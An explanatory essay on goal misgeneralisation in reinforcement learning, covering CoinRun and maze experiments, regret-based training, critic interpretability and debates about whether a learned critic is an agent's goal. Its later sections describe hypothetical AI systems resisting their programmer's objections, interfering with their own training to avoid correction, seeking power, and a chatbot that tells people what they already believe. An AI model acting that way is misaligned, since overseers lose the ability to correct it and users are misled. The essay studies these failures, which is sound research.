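Suppose a designer wants an agent to get coins in a video game and gives it a reward of 10 for touching one. In every training level, the coin lies at the far right. A second reward function that gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end would give the same reward at the same moment throughout training, so it would produce the same returns, temporal-difference errors and updates to the actor and the critic. Two training runs that start from the same network and use the same random numbers would therefore end with identical networks, whichever of the two reward functions each run used.

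In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal, so it earns little reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe their results in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first experimental demonstrations of this problem.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from a loss of competence. An agent that loses its skills on unfamiliar levels, and so gets stuck or falls into lava, can only do harm by accident. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can use them to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the designer's standard. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward misspecification, where the unwanted behaviour scores highly, because a goal-misgeneralising agent scores poorly on the reward function that trained it.

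Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimisation" in 2019 for cases where a learned model itself searches for ways to meet an inner objective. If that objective differs from the designer's, goal misgeneralisation can follow. But a network can also misgeneralise without any internal search, for example by pressing "right" in nearly every situation. A network that does search may have the correct objective and still pursue it by unwanted means, as when a prediction system makes its own predictions come true. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

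### Telling a wrong goal from lost skills

To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's recorded path, $\tau$ (tau):

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The sum on the left gives the probability of the path if the agent is trying to maximise some reward function $R$, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights $\eta$. The sum on the right gives the probability of the path if it comes from a fixed rule $d$ that turns observations into actions without any goal. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward and its paths are more probable under the goal-directed explanation.

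The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Their method assigned a 99.99 per cent probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that headed straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and 7 per cent to paths that wandered at random until they crossed a familiar route. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, so the results test the definition rather than a trained agent. They acknowledge that the calculations quickly become intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify how low a "low reward" has to be.

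### Why the substitute can win

Goal misgeneralisation has two preconditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail elsewhere. Some proxy objective must also correlate with the reward during training and diverge from it later. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions weak, since almost every real-world problem meets them.

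The outcome then depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy that replaces the intended objective to correlate with the reward in training and to be easier to learn than that objective. It may be easier because it uses features that are simpler for the network. "Move right" calls for much the same output everywhere, while "go to the coin" requires the network to find the coin and adjust its output to the coin's position. A proxy may also be easier because the agent encounters it more often. An agent that needs keys to open chests comes across keys before it earns anything from a chest.

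They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. They also cite Satinder Singh and colleagues, who found in 2010 that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more true reward when they train on a proxy. However, these reasons are expectations, and the experiments do not separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency.

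### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train all the agents in these experiments on games adapted from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates the levels. Unless they state otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was in a random accessible place, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

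An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small lead may reflect only its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin at test time, and larger shares helped more. Only in these levels do the two reward functions from the earlier example pay differently, so only these levels contain evidence about which one the designer chose. The other levels varied in layout and difficulty, but no amount of that variety could resolve the ambiguity. (Even without any such levels,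 the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated it as invisible, so the coin was not entirely without influence.)

A maze experiment gave a similar result. During training, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The mouse became more likely to look for the cheese as the region grew, but it kept relying on position until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner no longer perfectly predicted the reward.

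In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed randomly, so it could not rely on position. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects. The training reward was correct for either goal.

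Networks do not always prefer colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape mattered more than colour, as earlier work on image-recognition networks had suggested. This experiment and the one that found a preference for colour used different drawings and training set-ups, and small choices like these may determine which proxy an agent learns.

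In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, not just as a means of opening chests. In the test levels, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

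A critic can contribute to this even when its estimates are accurate in training. While chests are plentiful, each new key leads to another reward, so the true value rises with every key, and so does an accurate critic's estimate. In a level with more keys than chests, the same estimate is too high. The reward function also penalises collecting extra keys only weakly. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by about 5 per cent.

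### What the CoinRun critic had learned

Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun critic separately from the actor by computing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They concluded that the critic valued the proxy instead of the coin.

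This conclusion needs care because a critic estimates the return under the current policy. If the actor will run past a coin, the coin adds nothing to the return, and a correct critic should ignore it too. The images from the end of a level are better evidence. An actor that arrives there earns the full reward if a coin lies in its path and nothing if there is no coin, so a correct estimate would depend heavily on the coin. The critic's estimate did not, because its training never included the end of a level without a coin, so no temporal-difference error had corrected it.

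In the other test, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But every time the actor reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right (n = 114).

Langosco and colleagues inferred that the critic had learned the proxy "move to the wall" and the actor had learned "move right". They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases. In their view, such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value function.

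### How actor and critic can disagree without a training error

According to Langosco and colleagues, an actor that generalised consistently with its critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. But PPO does not ensure this consistency. The critic influences the actor only through training, and nothing in training makes the two agree in situations it did not include. When the actor acts, it computes action probabilities from the image without using the critic. An agent that used its critic as an evaluator while acting might well have turned back.

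Suppose a corridor has four positions, a coin just beyond the fourth pays 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An actor that always moves right is optimal, and a critic that estimates 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the four positions is correct. If the coin is then removed and the corridor extended, the actor's simplest continuation is to keep moving right. But the critic may give the new positions a low value because they look unlike the ones that used to come just before a reward. It would then disagree with the actor, even though both were correct in training.

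The disagreement would matter if training continued. Suppose the critic estimates 1 just before the wall and 0.3 just beyond it. Passing through earns no reward, so the temporal-difference error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.3 - 1 = -0.73$. If one-step errors trained the actor, it would at first learn to stop at the wall. It would stop being pushed to do so only after the critic had learned that stopping there earns no reward either.

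The critic played a large part in training the CoinRun actor. In the episode that Langosco and colleagues plot, the agent reaches the wall after about 35 steps. With their $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 35 steps away enters the advantage of the first action with a weight of $(0.999 \times 0.95)^{35}$, or about 0.16. Most of the credit for early actions therefore has to come through the critic's estimates. But if those estimates were accurate on the training levels, they favoured the same actions as the real rewards. Training with REINFORCE, which has no critic, would leave the same ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level. All of these agents were trained with PPO, which uses a critic, so the experiments cannot show whether a critic makes goal misgeneralisation more likely.

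Later work supports the idea that actors and critics pick up different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents whose actor and critic share most of a network with agents whose actor and critic have separate networks. For a PPO agent on Procgen, separating the networks reduced the actor's information about which training level the agent was in by 20 per cent and increased the critic's by 35 per cent. A critic that can identify a training level can memorise that level's value, but this does not help it on a new level. The result supports Langosco and colleagues only indirectly, because their actor and critic shared most of their layers.

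Garcin and colleagues also report that a separate critic tends to bias the actor's updates toward making the critic's learning task easier. They attribute this bias to the critic's role as a baseline. A critic used only as a baseline could not have this effect, but their agents also used the critic for bootstrapping.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Engineers often train a network on several tasks in turn, and a goal from an early task can persist through training on later ones. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find one or two coloured shapes in succession, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs. The training reward did not specify how to choose between two objects, but the choices were orderly. When Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs.

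They explain the choices with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. When the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring's red color already gives it a value of 1, and the missing 1 splits evenly between red and ring. Red ends at 1.5, ring at 0.5, and cross remains at 1. The red cross is then worth 2.5 and the red ring only 2, so the agent prefers the old goal to the one it trained on last.

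The experiments showed this pattern. Features from the first goal kept their value after the second stage, while repeated features gained value and made new ones harder to learn. A version of the model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, on a single kind of maze, and measured the actors' choices without examining the critics.

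### Training on the levels where goals diverge

If a few levels can reveal the right goal, a training method could look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed and tested such methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if the agent can lose reward by pursuing the proxy there.

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce such an agent. If every level is distinguishing after deployment, the same agent could lose nearly all of the possible return.

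The alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return on a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

$V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy learns to reduce that regret. This method doesn't require knowing the proxy in advance. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, however rare, and on any mix of levels.

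Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier experiments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with no such levels and with only such levels. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be for ordinary training to produce the intended behaviour.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
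|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. With cheese in the corner, every regret-based method tested produced the intended behaviour at a share of 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares.

The results depended on how the adversary found levels and measured regret. Prioritized level replay stores and reuses high-regret levels, and ACCEL also makes small random changes to them. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best return for each level, it prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three tasks whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. When the share was zero, it succeeded only if its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

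The true best return is usually unknown, so practical methods substitute the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, this made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. Suppose the best possible return on a level with many spare keys is 3, but the agent earns 1, its highest return there so far. The estimated regret is 0 instead of 2, so the adversary drops the level even though the agent needs it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a value network might give better estimates. That could be difficult with a critic like the one in CoinRun, which assigned a high value to the end of a level whether or not there was a coin.

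The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the agent can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward function is correct on those levels. The first condition may be easy to meet in a simulator. The second is harder, since designers may not have thought about how to reward behavior in rare situations.

### Getting outside help to choose the goal

Other remedies add information that the training reward lacks. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 CoinRun test levels without reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the new images with the training data and produced two reward functions that each fitted the training rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After a further 100,000 steps of training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of the test levels, compared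 with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. An agent that instead maximised the average of the two functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent.

A single human choice therefore resolved most of the ambiguity in the training reward. But the agent needed images from the new environment beforehand, and these will not always be available. ACE is also a proprietary algorithm, and several of its testers worked for the company behind it.

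Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, instead of a person to judge a maze agent's behavior. They paused the agent's training, ran it in mazes with the cheese in random places, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of its attempts. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to supply the reward for the rest of the training, which took place in the original mazes. Those mazes confined the cheese to one region, and the method improved the agent's test results for seven of the ten region sizes tried.

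The method did not help when the cheese was always in the same corner, because reaching the cheese then also meant reaching the corner, and even a perfect reward model could not have rewarded one without the other. The improvement was greatest at a region size of 4. With large regions there was less room for improvement, because ordinary training already taught the agent to look for the cheese.

### Looking inside a value network

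A critic produces a single number for each situation, so researchers can change part of its input and see whether the number changes. They can also use attribution, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect that number.

In 2020, Hilton and colleagues applied attribution methods to a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They found moments when the network responded to features that were not in the image, which explained some of the errors in its value function. These moments were too short to affect the agent's behaviour. They then edited the network's weights to blind the agent to certain hazards, and confirmed that the edited agents failed at those hazards. This editing test is stronger evidence than an attribution map because it tests a prediction about behaviour.

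Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps for their own CoinRun critic. In these maps, the wall at the end of the level showed at least as strongly as the coin. But the signs of the attributions were hard to interpret, and buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the critic's value estimate. The maps alone could not rule out that the coin also affected the estimate, so the comparison across 950 images is better evidence of what the critic assigned high value to.

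Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested a PPO critic by editing its input one feature at a time. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, which pays 1 for the first completion of each of 22 tasks. One task is to collect a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 situations from just before the agent collected its first diamond, and made versions without the diamond, without the pickaxe and without either. In 95.61 per cent of cases, the critic gave its highest estimate to the version with both, so its estimates reflected the pickaxe requirement. A critic that had merely associated diamonds with reward would have valued a visible diamond with or without the pickaxe.

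The same method showed that the critic relies on a shortcut. The agent has no memory, and the critic's estimates fall as the agent's inventory fills up, because a full inventory usually means that few rewards remain. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late scenes from 10,000 episodes. In 89.1 per cent of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the estimate for both scenes. Inferring the remaining rewards from the inventory is reasonable in training, but it fails if an agent has lost its tools or starts with a full set.

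Their agent also ended 69.0 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava. The reward function explains much of this behaviour, which might otherwise look like a strange substitute goal. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each unit of health it loses and gains 0.1 for each unit it regains, while lava ends the episode without a penalty. With discounting, the later gain is worth less than the earlier loss. Once the agent has completed the tasks, staying alive therefore has a negative expected return, and a correct critic would rate it below death. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84 per cent of the situations just before the agent entered lava.

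When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, a newly trained agent stopped doing this. It also collected diamonds more often, although the reward for a diamond had not changed. This suggests that the original actor had been giving up rewards it could have collected, so the reward function was probably not the only fault. The critic's estimates alone could not have separated the two causes.

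These tests cover only one trained agent, and the diamond test covers only situations on the way to success. They also depend on researchers thinking of the right feature to change. Even a complete account of a critic would not explain the actor, and the permeable wall shows that the two can diverge.

Some researchers therefore make the actor readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the actor's network with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no checks that a person can follow. In one example, an agent was trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed, before any testing, that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent then got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this looks more like lost competence than pursuit of a wrong goal.

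## Whether a learned critic is the agent's goal

The CoinRun actor ran straight through the wall its critic rated most highly, because it chose its moves without using the critic's ratings. A planning agent could instead use a learned model of the world to predict where several plans lead, then carry out the plan its critic rates highest. Some AI safety researchers conclude that such an agent's goal is whatever its critic rates highly, while others think a trained agent's values lie mostly outside the critic.

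### The planning-agent argument

The argument has four premises.

1. The agent compares imagined plans before it acts.
2. It ranks them by a learned value estimate, not by the reward function.
3. Many value estimates fit the rewards it has received so far.
4. It will meet situations unlike the ones in which it received them.

If all four hold, the agent may pursue something that neither the reward function nor the designer favours.

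Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 10 when a person inspects the floor and finds it clean. The training rooms had bare floors, so a floor with no dirt in view was always clean. A critic that values clean floors and one that values floors with no dirt in view would both fit the rewards from training. The robot then moves to a house with rugs, where the inspector looks under them. Sweeping leaves the floor clean nine times in ten, while pushing the dirt under a rug always hides it.

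| Plan | Average reward | Critic that values clean floors | Critic that values no dirt in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the floor | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Push the dirt under a rug | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the second critic, the robot hides the dirt under the rug because the critic's estimate is wrong for a situation that training never included. The reward function is correct, since the inspector lifts the rug and gives no reward.

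If the robot keeps learning, the missing reward lowers that estimate, and after a few attempts the robot goes back to sweeping. So the argument matters most where a single mistake does lasting damage, or where the agent can prevent the correction. The conclusion is also only that the agent's aim may differ from the intended one. Establishing how often it would differ, and how much harm would follow, requires further claims.

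### Byrnes's threat model

*My AGI Threat Model* gives a detailed version of the argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can understand the world and get things done about as broadly as people can. Byrnes describes a planner with a learned world model and value function, which he thinks is roughly how the human brain works. He considers this design a natural extension of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and video games by planning with a learned model.

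In his model, all the learned parts keep learning after deployment, because the agent has to evaluate ideas it has just acquired. Suppose it values inventing a better microscope and then notices that a smaller laser would make one possible. The value function must now value inventing the smaller laser highly, or the agent could not break problems into parts.

The same mechanism can turn a means into an end. Byrnes imagines an AGI that should do what its programmer wants, when the programmer very much wants to solve climate change. If training goes slightly wrong, the AGI may value solving climate change for its own sake, and go on pursuing it after the programmer objects. (The agent in Keys and Chests did something similar on a small scale when it collected keys that opened nothing.)

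Byrnes gives several reasons to expect the value function to diverge from the sum of rewards. One is that rewards are ambiguous. In his example, the same penalty could be for lying or for getting caught lying. A value function that values the reward signal itself fits every possible reward history, so the rewards can never rule it out.

The algorithm may also credit the wrong cause. Byrnes retells a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took them for love and later found that she was coming down with flu. Early on, the agent would have no motive to prevent such mistakes, because its motives come from credit assignment.

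The agent's concepts may also change. Suppose it values doing what a certain person wants, and at first models that person as having one consistent set of wants. Later it learns that people want contradictory things, and different things in different settings. The old value now has to attach to some new concept, and the reward history may not determine which. Byrnes stresses that this could happen after years of good behaviour.

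Finally, an agent that understands its own training may interfere with it. People do this when they leave their phone in another room to avoid temptation, changing their future rewards to protect a current goal. The cleaning robot could likewise keep the inspector away from the rug, and the estimate that led it to hide the dirt would then never be corrected.

Byrnes adds that a reward function can produce conflicting desires, such as wanting candy and wanting to be healthy. When one desire is weak, the agent may act on the other in a way that permanently undermines the weak one, as when someone who isn't hungry throws all the candy away. An engineer who meant to balance two motives could end up with an agent that has only one.

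These are reasons to expect some divergence, and they come mostly from human examples and from how temporal-difference learning works. No one had built an agent of this kind to test them on. Byrnes needs more assumptions to get from divergence to catastrophe, including that many groups can build such agents and that there is no easy, low-risk way to check whether a training method has produced safe values.

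His later writing puts more weight on the choice of reward function. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes the reward function as a slot in the source code that nobody yet knows how to fill safely. He does not expect good motives to appear by themselves. He argues that a MuZero whose reward was always zero would act at random forever and never begin to pursue justice.

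Byrnes also qualifies the claim that capable agents will seek power. The usual argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Byrnes now says power-seeking is not inevitable and depends on the agent having preferences about the future, especially the distant future. However, he expects an AGI without such preferences to achieve little and to lose out to competitors that have them.

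### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

A designer might try to avoid the problem by making part of the evaluator impossible to change. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes such a design. The agent searches for actions that minimise a cost, so a high cost corresponds to a low reward. A hard-wired intrinsic cost module measures the agent's momentary "discomfort". It might include terms for pain, a low battery and boredom, and others that make the agent enjoy human company and dislike human pain. LeCun wanted this module to be immutable so that the agent could not drift towards bad behaviour. A separate trainable critic learns to predict future costs.

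This design only partly fits the second premise. The intrinsic cost module can also evaluate future states that the world model predicts, so a fixed rule can score part of the imagined plan. The critic matters for costs that the agent has not imagined in detail.

Byrnes's response, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), begins with the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply without asking. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and removing all three terms would still not be enough, because useful aims such as designing a better solar cell can also give it a reason to seek control.

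LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about the social terms, so Byrnes guessed how they might work. In his reconstruction, people watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it has company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, with pain counting negatively, and then freeze the network.

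Byrnes then imagines the agent strapping people into beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin, so that they deliriously thank it. With equal weights and pain subtracted, this could score 10 on each of the first four questions and 1 for pain, a total of 39. A pleasant ordinary visit might score 10, 7, 10, 2 and 1, a total of 28. A critic that predicted both totals perfectly would rank the drugs higher. The fault is in the fixed cost, and making the module immutable would preserve it.

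The frozen network has to generalise from its labelled frames to the agent's future experience. The critic also has to generalise, from past costs to future plans, and an agent that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its past. If the critic wrongly gives one of these plans a very low cost, the search will tend to find it.

Byrnes does not claim to have shown that LeCun's design must fail, and he says he would criticize it differently if he read its social terms another way. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might address Byrnes's objections. LeCun expects alignment to be manageable, though he has said this is speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI.

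### What a critic trained on approval might learn

*What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), part of an online introduction to AI alignment, examines the third premise with an imaginary chatbot. The actor proposes a text. A model predicts how the user will reply, and in doing so represents whether the text is true and what the user will think of it. The critic estimates the reward from these internal representations. If the estimate is high, the chatbot sends the text. Otherwise, the actor tries again. A person then rates how harmless, helpful and honest the text is, and the critic learns to predict the ratings.

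The critic might learn to favor honesty. The model probably tracks mismatches between the text and what the model represents as true, because they help predict the user's reaction, and the critic could lower its estimate when such a mismatch is large. But the model probably also tracks mismatches between the text and what the user believes, and the critic could lower its estimate for those just as easily.

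Suppose the person rates a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, giving 1 to answers that seem correct and 0 to the others. The person knows the truth on 90 questions and is mistaken on the other 10.

| Answer | Person believes it | Reward | Honesty rule predicts | Belief rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
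| False | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The honesty rule gets 20 of the 200 ratings wrong and the belief rule gets none wrong, so training favours the belief rule. A chatbot that follows the belief rule earns 100 on these questions, and one that always tells the truth earns 90. The belief-rule chatbot will also tell people what they already believe on subjects where they are mostly mistaken.

This is a case of reward misspecification, where the fault is in the feedback. The person rewarded falsehoods, and the critic predicted the person's ratings correctly. A better critic would only make the chatbot better at saying what people believe, so the remedy is better feedback.

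If the training questions had included only the 90 on which the person was right, every rating would have been correct, and both rules would have predicted all of them. Whether the critic learned honesty would then depend on which rule was easier for the network to learn. If it learned the belief rule, and honest experts later judged the chatbot on harder questions, the critic would overestimate the reward for popular errors. This would be a different fault, an error in the critic despite correct ratings.

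Now suppose experts correct the ratings on some of the 10 disputed questions. Once they correct 6, the honesty rule makes 8 errors and the belief rule makes 12, so the honesty rule predicts the ratings better. But if the critic can tell which questions the experts will check, it might learn a third rule, which tracks what the person giving the rating will believe and makes no errors. Feedback from experts helps most if the chatbot can't predict who will check what, or if the experts check everything.

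*What Values May an AI Learn?* generalizes from this example that whenever people make predictable mistakes in their ratings, a critic that predicts the mistakes will outperform one that has learned the intended value. The post mentions scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people rate more accurately, but its author doubts that this would be enough. The example is a thought experiment, and the author warns that a real critic could learn something much messier than either rule.

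### Do agents plan with a critic?

The first two premises describe an agent with a separate world model, actor and critic. *What Values May an AI Learn?* explicitly excludes present language models, which are not built this way. They are first trained on human writing, and the author thinks this probably explains much of why they mostly behave well. Some of their training methods use a critic, such as the PPO runs that Wei and colleagues studied, but the finished model normally writes its answers without it.

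Byrnes also separates language models from planning agents. In the 2026 revision of his series, he argues that the good behaviour of language models is no evidence that planning agents will be safe, because language models get most of their abilities by imitating people. If he is right that the two differ so much, we can also learn little about language models from the argument about planning agents.

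Demski raised a related doubt in the comments under *My AGI Threat Model*. Byrnes expects the value function to keep changing after deployment, but Demski thought the field was moving towards one huge round of training on data so varied that the network learns how to learn. Such an agent could handle new ideas without any update to a critic. It might still have goals, but they would not be in an explicitly labelled component.

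Even a planning agent doesn't have to rely on a critic for everything. A chess program can score a finished game by the rules and needs a learned estimate only for unfinished ones. Demski wanted planning agents to have similar direct access to their reward function, because an agent that must learn to predict its rewards may end up aiming at the reward signal. He admitted that writing the reward function by hand is "also asking for trouble".

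Byrnes answered that an agent in a complicated world cannot compute future rewards exactly, since they may depend on things like whether a person will be pleased. He compared the reward function to an outsider who occasionally edits the agent's goals. When the agent does something bad, the learning algorithm identifies what motivated the action and assigns it a lower value. Between edits, the agent ranks plans by its current values. In this view, the agent has no automatic reason to seek reward, but the edits may not produce the values the designer intended.

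### Reward is not the optimization target

AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued more broadly against equating an agent's goal with its training signal in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it but does not by default make the agent want reward.

One of his examples is an agent that learns to put trash in a bin. A person presses a button when the agent succeeds, and each press strengthens the computations that were active, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the agent later finds out what the button does, it has no reason to care that pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, because its training strengthened thoughts about trash rather than about the button.

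The policy gradient supports this reading. The reward, or the advantage computed from it, only scales each update, and the actor never receives it as an input. The critic's estimate enters the update in the same way. An actor trained with a critic therefore need not aim at high estimates or at reward.

Turner agrees with the planning-agent argument that a trained agent's goal can differ from the reward, but gives a reason not to extend the argument to every actor-critic system. That reason applies less to a planner that ranks plans by the critic's estimate, because such a planner uses the estimate to make its decision.

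There is disagreement about whether long training would eventually make reward the agent's goal. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers it unsurprising if a critic trained to predict reward ends up valuing reward, or something very close to it. Possible precautions are to keep the AI from knowing about its own training, or to teach it good values early and then stop training the critic.

In Turner's example, the answer might depend on what the critic tracks and how the agent uses its estimates. Suppose the person forgets to press the button after 2 of every 100 successes. A critic that tracks trash in the bin will wrongly predict a reward those 2 times, while one that tracks the button will always be right. If the critic can observe the button, further training will push it towards tracking the button. If it can't, or if the person never forgets, the rewards won't push it towards the button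 over the trash. Tracking the button changes only the critic's estimates, so the agent will seize the button only if those estimates determine its actions.

### Are the agent's values in the actor?

Some researchers think an agent's values lie in the habits of its actor. People discussed this view in the comments on *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post by Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain. Herd suggests instead that human preferences are largely the estimates of a critic in the brain.

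One commenter answered that heroin would strongly excite their reward system, but that it would be wrong to say they prefer it. On this view, avoiding heroin is a habit learned from a lifetime of the critic's signals, even though the critic would respond favorably to the drug itself. Anyone who studied only the reward circuitry would conclude that heroin was valuable and miss the person's actual preference, which is stored in the actor.

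Herd replied that people avoid heroin because they imagine a life of addiction, and the critic gives that part of the imagined future a very low value. He agreed that the actor controls much of behaviour, but pointed out that the critic trained it. He also argued that the critic controls behaviour directly when people think about outcomes before acting.

Part of the dispute is about which consequences the critic evaluates. Suppose the drug brings a reward of 20 at once and then a reward of −1 a day for 100 days. Ignoring discounting, an accurate estimate over the whole period is −80, while an estimate that covers only the first hour is 20. Herd meant the first kind of estimate and the commenter the second. Herd accepted that if the likely consequences don't occur to someone, the decision rests on the expected pleasure. So even in a planner, the choice depends on the world model as well as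 the critic, because the world model determines which consequences the critic evaluates.

The actor also matters if it proposes the plans. Suppose a critic wrongly gives one terrible plan the highest value, and the actor proposes this plan once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that chooses the highest-rated of 10 proposals will carry out the terrible plan about 1 per cent of the time, and an agent that chooses from 5,000 will carry it out more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the proposals are independent and that the actor doesn't change. The more the agent searches, the more its behaviour depends on the critic rather than on what the actor tends to propose. In training, the actor would also learn to propose the plans that the critic rates highly.

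### How much does the reward history leave open?

The third premise could be true but matter little if nearly all the value estimates that fit the rewards also agreed about new situations. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope. It predicts that very different minds will learn many of the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because those concepts reflect structure in the world. If so, a critic that takes input from an agent's world model would at least be working with concepts familiar to humans.

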